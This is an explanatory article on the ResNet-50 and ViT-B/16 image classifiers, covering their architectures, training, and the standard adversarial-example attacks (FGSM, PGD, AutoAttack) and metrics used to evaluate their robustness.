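# ResNet-50 and ViT-B image classifiers: how they work and why they are common attack targets

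## What does an image classifier compute, and what is an attack on it?

ResNet-50 and ViT-B are neural networks that assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image. ViT-B dates from 2020 and is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and passes information between all of them. Computer-vision researchers use both as reference models and as targets in the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model misclassify them. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Although the two networks have little in common internally, they share the same task, training objective and standard attacks.

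### The task and the data

The usual input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. It returns 1,000 scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet-1k, the dataset of an annual image recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The dataset's makers took the classes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and chose them so that no class contains another. Some are narrow, such as the 120 dog breeds. The team collected images by querying search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each image showed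 the intended class. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. Each image has exactly one label, even when it shows several objects, so a model can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture.

Researchers normally score models on the validation set because the organisers keep the test labels secret, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class matches the label. Older papers often give error rates instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports top-1 error and top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes. From here on, "accuracy" alone means top-1 accuracy.

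### From scores to a gradient

Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. Write z_i for the score of class i and y for the true class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there were only three classes, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. If the first two scores swap, the loss rises to 1.41 and the prediction is wrong.

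Gradient descent lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights, written θ. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient ∇_θ L, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇_θ L, where η sets the step size. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They computed each step on 256 images, started with η = 0.1, divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling, and trained for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the training set.

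The same calculation can run one stage further, to the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, treat the image x as the variable, and backpropagation returns ∇_x L: 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. Lecture slides from Northwestern University, Interactive Audio Lab's *DL adversarial examples*, set the two procedures next to each other. Training goes downhill on the loss by changing the weights, and an attack goes uphill by changing the image. The input gradient has a readable form:

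∇_x L = −(1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

A step along the gradient of the loss with respect to the image lowers the true class's score and raises the others, with the most weight on the wrong classes that already have the highest probability. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that most later work uses. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a set of changes to the pixel values, that solves

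maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 1. The symbol ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. All the images within ε of the original form what mathematicians call a norm ball. (Adversarial training puts this maximisation inside the training loop, so that the network learns from attacked images.) The loss is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants, which is a wrong class with the top score. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do and targeted if the attacker has picked one.

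Four norms are common. The table gives each one for a three-value perturbation, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), and for a perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) | Every value moved by 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one value | 0.04 | 0.0157 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 | 6.09 |
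| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 2,361 |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 | 150,528 |

An ℓ∞ budget permits a faint change everywhere, while an ℓ0 budget permits changes of any strength in a few places (some papers count whole pixels, others single colour values). Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared by their numbers alone. For example, a perturbation that uses a full ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 everywhere on an ImageNet image has an ℓ2 size of 6.09 (last column), which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 3.

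Most results on ResNet-50 and ViT-B use the ℓ∞ norm, for which the natural unit is one grey level. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one grey level is 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Grey levels | Share of the full range | Where a value of 120 may end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | 0.1% | 119.745 to 120.255 |
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | 119 to 121 |
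| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |

The smallest of these budgets, 0.001, is about a quarter of one grey level, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store. Saving the attacked picture rounds a pixel value of 120.255 back to 120, which removes the attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that 8-bit images discard everything below 1/255 of the range. A result at 0.001 still measures how steeply the network's output varies around an image, but as a security result it covers only an attacker who can feed fractional pixel values directly into the network, not one who uploads a photograph.

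Interpreting a budget also requires knowing the pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example uses ε = 0.007 against GoogLeNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. They explain that this equals the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two grey levels. Classifiers commonly subtract an average from the pixels before the first layer, and many also rescale them, so a budget is well defined only if it refers to the image before these changes.

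### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the simplest attack on this problem, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

FGSM raises each value by ε where its gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where it is negative. The size of the gradient doesn't affect the step because the ℓ∞ constraint limits each value's change separately, and if the loss were linear in the pixels, changing every value by the full ε would increase it most. The loss is not linear, so this step may not be the best one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and does not search for the smallest or best perturbation.

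Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) )

The projection Π replaces the image with the nearest permitted one. For ℓ∞, it clips each value to within ε of its original and also, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) specifies, to the valid range of pixel values. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε.

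Here are two steps on three colour values, with ε = 4 and α = 3, all in grey levels. The gradient signs are invented.

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 200 | 254 |
| Gradient sign, step 1 | + | − | + |
| After moving 3 levels | 123 | 197 | 257 |
| After projection | 123 | 197 | 255 |
| Gradient sign, step 2 | + | + | + |
| After moving 3 levels | 126 | 200 | 258 |
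| After projection | 124 | 200 | 255 |

Value A reaches 126, which exceeds the budget because it is six levels from the original 120, so projection returns it to 124. Value C stops at 255, which is white, with most of its budget unused. Value B shows why PGD takes more than one step. Its gradient changes sign after the other values move, so PGD reverses B's direction, whereas FGSM would leave B at 196.

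Taking several smaller steps can fool a network far more often than FGSM's single step. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of attacks. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on images that no attack had altered, using 1,000 ImageNet-style test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled the network on 49.2% of the test images, and ten steps of 1.6/255 each fooled it on 99.6%.

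PGD usually begins at a random point inside the ball, and a careful evaluator restarts it several times in case one run gets stuck. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). The end points were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

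### AutoAttack

PGD sometimes does much worse than it should. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to the fixed step size, which the evaluator has to guess, and to the cross-entropy loss. When the network gives the true class a probability of almost 1, both parts of the gradient formula above become so small that computer arithmetic rounds them to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 classifier on which PGD had been nearly useless and divided its scores by a constant. The same attack then measured the classifier's weakness much more accurately.

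Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune.

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** swaps the cross-entropy for a ratio of differences between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves a ratio unchanged, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
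- **Targeted FAB** searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary into another class, where the two APGD attacks look for the highest loss within a given budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help, which makes it a check on models whose gradients are misleading.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Three of the defended classifiers that Croce and Hein tested show why one attack is not enough. The figures are the percentages of images that each classifier still classified correctly. The ImageNet classifier is from Engstrom and colleagues (2019), and the two CIFAR-10 defences are from Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020).

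| | Engstrom, ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Pang, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Xiao, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.4 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| APGD-CE | 31.0 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 27.7 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Targeted FAB | 28.4 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 46.8 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 27.6 | 0.0 | 18.5 |

Pang and colleagues' classifier had no robustness, but APGD-CE alone would have made it look almost unbreakable. On Xiao and colleagues' classifier, FAB failed on every image and the gradient-free attack did best. Across 49 such models, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. For this reason, robustness figures from before 2020 that rest on a single attack deserve suspicion.

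AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard described by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) in *RobustBench*. For ImageNet, the leaderboard limits perturbations to an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. AutoAttack's four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the prediction step, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. Plain ResNet-50 and ViT-B have none of these features.

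### What the attacker has to work with

FGSM, PGD and three of AutoAttack's four parts are white-box attacks because they need the target's gradients, and so its weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly, as attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. NIST says the main reason to study such strong assumptions is to test a system against the worst case.

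An attacker without the weights can use query-based or transfer attacks. Query-based attacks send images to the target and use either the scores it returns for each class, as Square Attack does, or only the predicted label. According to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Transfer attacks don't need to query the target to create the images. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a different model, called the surrogate, and tries the resulting images on the target. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-50 as their default surrogate. A model with no robustness to a white-box attack can still classify most transferred images correctly, so a robustness figure means little without knowing the type of attack.

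### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In principle, robust accuracy covers every permitted perturbation, but Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for norm balls even with single-layer networks. Another permitted perturbation may succeed where an attack failed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

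Papers on transfer attacks tend to report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. This rate depends on which images the attacker starts from. The ImageNet classifier in the table above has 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy, so the success rate is 72.4% over all test images, but (63.4 − 27.6) / 63.4, or 56%, over only the images it classified correctly before the attack.

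Sample size also matters, because strong attacks are slow and researchers often run them on a subset of the images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) measured clean accuracy on the full ImageNet evaluation set but robust accuracy on 1,000 images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so a gap of one or two points between a ResNet and a ViT is weak evidence that either is harder to fool.

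## How does ResNet-50 turn an image into a label?

ResNet-50 passes an image through 49 convolutional layers, averages the result over all positions and computes 1,000 class scores from the averages. Before the averaging, the image shrinks from 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of values at each position grows from 3 to 2,048. Earlier convolutional networks worked in much the same way. ResNet made much deeper networks trainable by adding the residual connection, which carries the input of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the group's output.

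### Convolution, stride and ReLU

A convolutional layer passes small filters across its input. The input consists of channels, each of which is one grid of values (three for a colour image). A filter is a set of weights that covers a few neighbouring positions, such as 3 by 3, in all the channels. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products:

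out(i, j, c) = Σ_{u,v,d} w_c(u, v, d) · in(s·i + u, s·j + v, d)

Here c indexes the filters, u and v index the positions under the filter, and d indexes the input channels. The stride s is the number of positions the filter moves between adjacent outputs. Each filter produces one output channel.

Suppose a 3×3 filter on a single channel has the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row. Over a dark-to-bright edge, with 0.2 in the left column and 0.8 in the right, the output is 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. Over a uniform area it is 0, and over the same edge reversed it is −1.8. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns the −1.8 into 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one linear operation.

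ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights each, or 9,408 in all. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output values would need about 121 billion. The filters move two pixels at a time, so the output is 112 by 112, half the height and width of the image.

### Batch normalisation

Between each convolution and the next ReLU comes batch normalisation, a step from Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* (2015). During training, it takes all the values of one channel, across every position and every image in the current batch, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². It then rescales each value x:

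x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + c)

y = γ·x̂ + β

The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. Each channel has its own γ and β, learned during training, which let the network undo the rescaling where that helps. At test time, fixed averages from training replace the batch's mean and variance. Batch normalisation then only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so the prediction for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

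Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation to Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and it reached 72.2% accuracy in 13.3 million training steps instead of 31 million. They argued that each layer trains more easily when the distribution of its inputs stays stable.

That explanation has not held up well. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) added random noise after the normalisation layers of a CIFAR-10 network, changing the noise distribution at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the unnormalised one. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation helps by making the loss smoother, which keeps the gradient accurate over a longer distance and so allows larger training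 steps.

### Why adding layers made networks worse

By 2015, researchers had good evidence that adding layers improves image classification, but only up to a point. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks (without residual connections) of 18 and 34 layers, and residual versions with the same number of parameters. The table gives top-1 error on the ImageNet validation set, with scores averaged over ten crops of each image.

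| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers made the plain network slightly worse and the residual network 2.85 percentage points better. Kaiming He and colleagues called the plain network's decline the degradation problem. Overfitting does not explain it, because the 34-layer plain network also had the higher error on its own training images. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and letting the other 16 pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find a solution that good, even with three times as many steps.

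Vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero as they pass back through many layers, were the usual explanation for why deep networks trained poorly. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this cause unlikely because their plain networks used batch normalisation and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

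### The residual connection

A residual block computes

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F is a short stack of convolutions, with their normalisation and ReLUs. The added x travels along what researchers call a shortcut or skip connection. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. A plain block would have to reproduce x exactly through several nonlinear layers. He and colleagues did not expect doing nothing to be the best choice in practice, but they argued that a small correction to x is easier to learn than a whole new function. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the layers of residual networks did produce generally smaller outputs than those of plain networks.

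The same team worked out the consequences for gradients a year later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, considered blocks with nothing after the addition. The input to any later block b is then the input to an earlier block a plus everything added in between:

x_b = x_a + Σ_{i=a}^{b−1} F_i(x_i)

Differentiating the loss L gives

∂L/∂x_a = ∂L/∂x_b · (1 + ∂/∂x_a Σ_{i=a}^{b−1} F_i(x_i))

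The 1 lets the gradient at block b reach block a directly, whatever the weights in between. In a plain network, the gradient is a product of one factor per layer, which can easily become tiny or huge when there are many layers.

The team tested this by altering the shortcuts of a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with 54 blocks. With ordinary shortcuts, its error was 6.61%. Multiplying every shortcut by 0.5 made training fail. The formula predicts this because 0.5⁵⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Putting a 1×1 convolution on every shortcut raised the error to 12.22%. Such a convolution can represent the unchanged input, so the network had lost no capacity but was harder to train.

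The argument applies less exactly to ResNet-50, which has a ReLU after every addition and a convolution on four of its 16 shortcuts. Unaltered shortcuts also seem to be essential in very deep networks, but at ResNet-50's depth they seem mainly to reduce computation. In the 2015 ImageNet experiments, a 34-layer network, also with 16 blocks, did slightly better with convolutions on all its shortcuts (24.19% error) than with convolutions only where the number of channels changed (24.52%).

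It also helps a little if each block starts training by passing its input through unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (a different group, at Amazon) set γ to zero at the start of training in the last normalisation layer of every block, so that F(x) began at zero (*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018). With batches of 1,024 images, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.93% to 76.37%. Batch normalisation may have a similar effect by itself. The thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work in which batch normalisation gave most blocks little weight early in training, so the signal mainly followed the shallower paths.

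### One image from start to finish

PyTorch, a widely used programming library, includes a version of ResNet-50 called *resnet50*. Before a photograph reaches the first layer, the preprocessing software resizes it to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224. It scales the values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts an average for each colour (0.485 for red) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229 for red). An attack budget of 4/255 therefore allows a change of up to about 0.069 in the red values entering the first layer.

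The table lists the stages an image passes through in the 2015 design. Output sizes are height × width × channels. The last column gives the receptive field, the width in pixels of the input square that can affect one output value.

| Part | Operation | Output | Parameters | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 224×224×3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stem | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112×112×64 | 9,536 | 7 |
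| Stem | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56×56×64 | 0 | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 3 blocks | 56×56×256 | 215,808 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 4 blocks | 28×28×512 | 1,219,584 | 99 |
| Stage 3 | 6 blocks | 14×14×1024 | 7,098,368 | 291 |
| Stage 4 | 3 blocks | 7×7×2048 | 14,964,736 | 483 |
| Output | global average pooling | 2,048 | 0 | whole image |
| Output | linear layer | 1,000 | 2,049,000 | whole image |

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window. Together with the first convolution, it forms the stem, which reduces the height and width to a quarter of their original size. In stages 2, 3 and 4, the first block halves the height and width again and doubles the number of channels. In total, the network halves the height and width five times, from 224 to 7.

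Global average pooling then averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions. For each of the 1,000 classes, the linear layer computes a score by taking a weighted sum of these averages and adding a constant. Because both steps are linear, the score for "goldfish" equals the average of the 49 scores that the same layer would give at the separate positions. A strong enough response at a few positions can therefore decide the class.

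The 50 in ResNet-50 is the total of one convolution in the stem, three in each of the 16 blocks and the final linear layer (1 + 48 + 1). This total excludes pooling, normalisation and the four convolutions on shortcuts.

### The bottleneck block

Each block has three convolutions. In most blocks of stage 1, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution works on those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores 256. A 1×1 filter covers only one position, so it mixes channels without mixing neighbouring positions. Kaiming He and colleagues called this three-convolution design a bottleneck and chose it mainly to save training time.

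| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1, 256 to 64 channels | 1 × 1 × 256 × 64 | 16,384 |
| 3×3, 64 to 64 channels | 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 | 36,864 |
| 1×1, 64 to 256 channels | 1 × 1 × 64 × 256 | 16,384 |
| Bottleneck block, total | | 69,632 |
| Two 3×3 layers at 256 channels | 2 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 | 1,179,648 |

The bottleneck needs about one-seventeenth of the weights of two full 3×3 layers. Each layer applies its weights at 56 by 56 positions, so it uses each weight 3,136 times per image. Two full layers would therefore take 3.7 billion multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition), almost as many as the whole of ResNet-50. Leaving the shortcut unaltered also saves weights, because a 1×1 convolution from 256 to 256 channels would add 65,536, nearly doubling the block's total.

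ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 parameters. Kaiming He and colleagues reported that it uses 3.8 billion multiply-adds per image, and PyTorch lists 4.09 billion for its slightly different version. Stage 4 contains 59% of the parameters but accounts for only 19% of the multiply-adds in the 2015 design, because its filters are applied at only 49 positions.

### Locality and translation equivariance

Two assumptions about images are part of this design before any training. One is locality: each layer combines only neighbouring values, so information from distant parts of the image meets only after many layers. Araujo, Norris and Sim's *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) covers how to calculate how far each value's inputs reach. Working backwards from a single output value, each layer l with filter width k_l and stride s_l widens the region r:

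r_{l−1} = s_l · r_l + (k_l − s_l)

One value after the stem's max pooling comes from 2 × 1 + (3 − 2) = 3 positions across in the previous layer, which in turn come from 2 × 3 + (7 − 2) = 11 pixels across in the image. By the end of stage 4, the region that feeds into one value is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image.

In practice, most of that region has little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the theoretical region. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of medical image reconstruction, uses the same finding to interpret newer networks. So a value in ResNet-50's last stage can depend on almost any pixel, but depends mostly on those near its own position.

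The other assumption is translation equivariance. A layer applies the same filters at every position, so if an object moves in the image, its features move by the same amount in the output. The network therefore doesn't need to learn a separate edge detector for each one. Global average pooling then discards most of the information about where a feature was, which should make the class scores almost independent of the object's position.

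When a layer's stride is above 1, shifting its input can change the output values instead of just moving them. Suppose a layer keeps every second value in a row, starting with the first. It turns 5, 0, 5, 0 into 5, 5, but if the row shifts by one position to 0, 5, 0, 5, the result is 0, 0. ResNet-50 halves its grid five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels line up exactly with the final 7×7 grid, and even then the image borders affect the result.

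*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that moving an image by one pixel can drastically change a network's output, and attributed this to the network discarding values without blurring first. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) added the blur, which made the outputs more stable. However, the 2018 study found that a one-pixel shift still changed the predictions of blurred networks about 15% of the time when the image's size differed from the sizes seen in training.

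Standard ResNet-50 has no built-in protection against changing its prediction when an image is shifted, but more recent designs do. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer, with random shifts that wrap around the image edge. The ordinary version kept its prediction for 83.7% of the images after whole-pixel shifts, while a version redesigned to avoid the problem kept it for 99.2%, with the same accuracy.

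### Several networks share the name

Papers use the name ResNet-50 for at least five designs. Attack results on one design may not hold for another, because the gradient that an attacker follows depends on every layer. The table compares accuracy before and after each change, and both figures in each pair come from the same study.

| Variant | Main change | Network tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
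| v1.5, or ResNet-B | stride 2 moves to the 3×3 layer | ResNet-50 | 76.21% | 76.66% |
| ResNet-D | also a new stem and pooling on shortcuts | ResNet-50 | 76.21% | 77.16% |
| Pre-activation, or v2 | normalisation and ReLU come before each convolution | ResNet-152 | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| BiT | also group normalisation and weight standardisation | ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 76.0% |

In the 2015 design, the first 1×1 convolution of stages 2, 3 and 4 has stride 2, so it skips three-quarters of its input. **ResNet-50 v1.5** avoids this loss by moving the stride to the 3×3 layer, where the filters overlap. The change goes back at least to a public code release that *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) credits with the idea. Moving the stride explains PyTorch's higher count of multiply-adds and narrows the final receptive field from 483 to 427 pixels. NVIDIA's *ResNet50 pretrained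 weights (PyTorch, AMP, ImageNet)* reports that v1.5 runs about 5% slower. Most recent papers probably attack this version, because PyTorch, NVIDIA and Hugging Face's *ResNet-50 v1.5* all supply it, and PyTorch and Hugging Face present it as the model from the 2015 paper.

**ResNet-D**, a variant from *Bag of Tricks*, keeps the v1.5 change and replaces the 7×7 convolution with three 3×3 ones. On the shortcuts that shrink the grid, it averages 2×2 squares, whereas the original skips three-quarters of the input there too. This name is also ambiguous, because *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) uses it for a network that also lacks the max pooling layer.

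The 2016 paper introduced pre-activation, which moves normalisation and ReLU ahead of each convolution. Nothing then follows the addition, so the paper's gradient formula holds more exactly. The benefit grows with depth. On CIFAR-10, error fell from 7.61% to 4.92% in a 1,001-layer network but only from 6.61% to 6.37% in a 110-layer one, so the change probably matters little for accuracy at 50 layers.

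**BiT.** *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) started from the pre-activation design and replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, from *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018). Group normalisation splits the channels into groups, 32 by default, and computes a mean and variance for each group within a single image. It also does this at test time, so perturbing an image changes the statistics used to rescale it. With two images per processor in training, ResNet-50's error was 24.1% with group normalisation and 34.7% with batch normalisation. In BiT's large-batch experiments, group normalisation alone cut accuracy to 70.2%, and adding weight standardisation, which rescales the filters' weights, brought it back to 76.0%.

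BiT models also differ in training data. The letters S, M and L in their names refer to the size of the training set (1.28 million, 14.2 million and about 300 million images), not the size of the network. A comparison between a BiT-M ResNet-50 and an ordinary one therefore reflects differences in block design, normalisation and training data together.

The choice of normalisation alone can change which images a network gets wrong. *SI-Score* (2021) compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, using pictures with objects of controlled size and position. The network with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects and less sensitive to an object's position. The network with batch normalisation was more accurate on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture.

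Networks with the same architecture can have different weights. PyTorch offers two sets for ResNet-50 v1.5. One was trained with a simple recipe close to the 2015 paper's and reaches 76.13% accuracy, and the other was trained with a newer recipe and reaches 80.858%. The "DEFAULT" setting loads the newer set, so attacks on PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 reported in two papers may have targeted different weights.

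## How does ViT-B turn an image into a label?

ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 square patches and turns each one into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. It adds a class token and passes all 197 tokens through 12 encoder layers, which share a design but have separate weights. A linear layer then computes the 1,000 class scores from the class token alone. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the transformer, a network for translating text, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues kept ViT's design as close to the transformer as they could, using image patches in place of words.

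### From pixels to tokens

Each image patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values each. The network lists a patch's 768 values in a fixed order and multiplies them by a learned matrix E, which gives 768 new numbers. The input and output sizes match by coincidence, since a patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and its projection also returns 768 numbers.

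This projection is a convolution. With filters 16 positions wide and a stride of 16, the convolution formula used for ResNet-50 becomes

out(i, j, c) = Σ_{u,v,d} w_c(u, v, d) · in(16i + u, 16j + v, d)

where u and v run from 0 to 15. The filters move by exactly their own width, so their windows never overlap, and the window at (i, j) is one image patch. Each of the 768 filters has 768 weights, which form one column of E. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* implements the step this way, as a convolution whose 14×14×768 output it rearranges into 196 tokens. In ResNet-50's first layer, by contrast, neighbouring windows overlap.

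The class token goes in front of the 196 patch tokens. It starts as the same 768 learned numbers for every image. The network then adds a position embedding, another learned vector, to each of the 197 tokens:

z_0 = [x_class; x_1 E; x_2 E; …; x_196 E] + E_pos

Without position embeddings, shuffling the image patches would leave the class scores unchanged, because nothing later in the network depends on the order of the tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with and without position embeddings, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's output using five ImageNet images per class. Accuracy was 64.2% with the embeddings and 61.4% without. Embeddings built from separate row and column parts reached 64.0%, no better than the plain ones.

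The three-point gap doesn't show how much a network trained with position embeddings relies on them, because the network without them had learned to do without. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, tested networks that had learned to use them. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, 20 of 3,840 features tracked position, nearly all of them tied to a band of one or two rows or columns. The team then moved these features between image patches without changing the pixels. Across three ViT-B/16 classifiers, scrambling the positions lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than a control swap that kept them correct. Some position information lies elsewhere, since a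 linear classifier could often still recover a patch's exact location after the team removed the features.

ViT-B/16 receives position information only once, at the input. Many newer vision transformers instead use rotary encodings, which supply it again in every attention layer. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six layers of such models, the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. In the models with ordinary position embeddings, the structure did not return once removed.

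### Self-attention

Self-attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. From each token z_i, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying it by three learned matrices:

q_i = z_i W_Q,  k_i = z_i W_K,  v_i = z_i W_V

It then compares every query with every key and uses the results to average the values:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

out_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

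The attention weight A_ij is the share of token j's value in token i's output. The first line is the softmax function again, so the weights in each row add up to 1. The number d is how many entries each query and key vector has.
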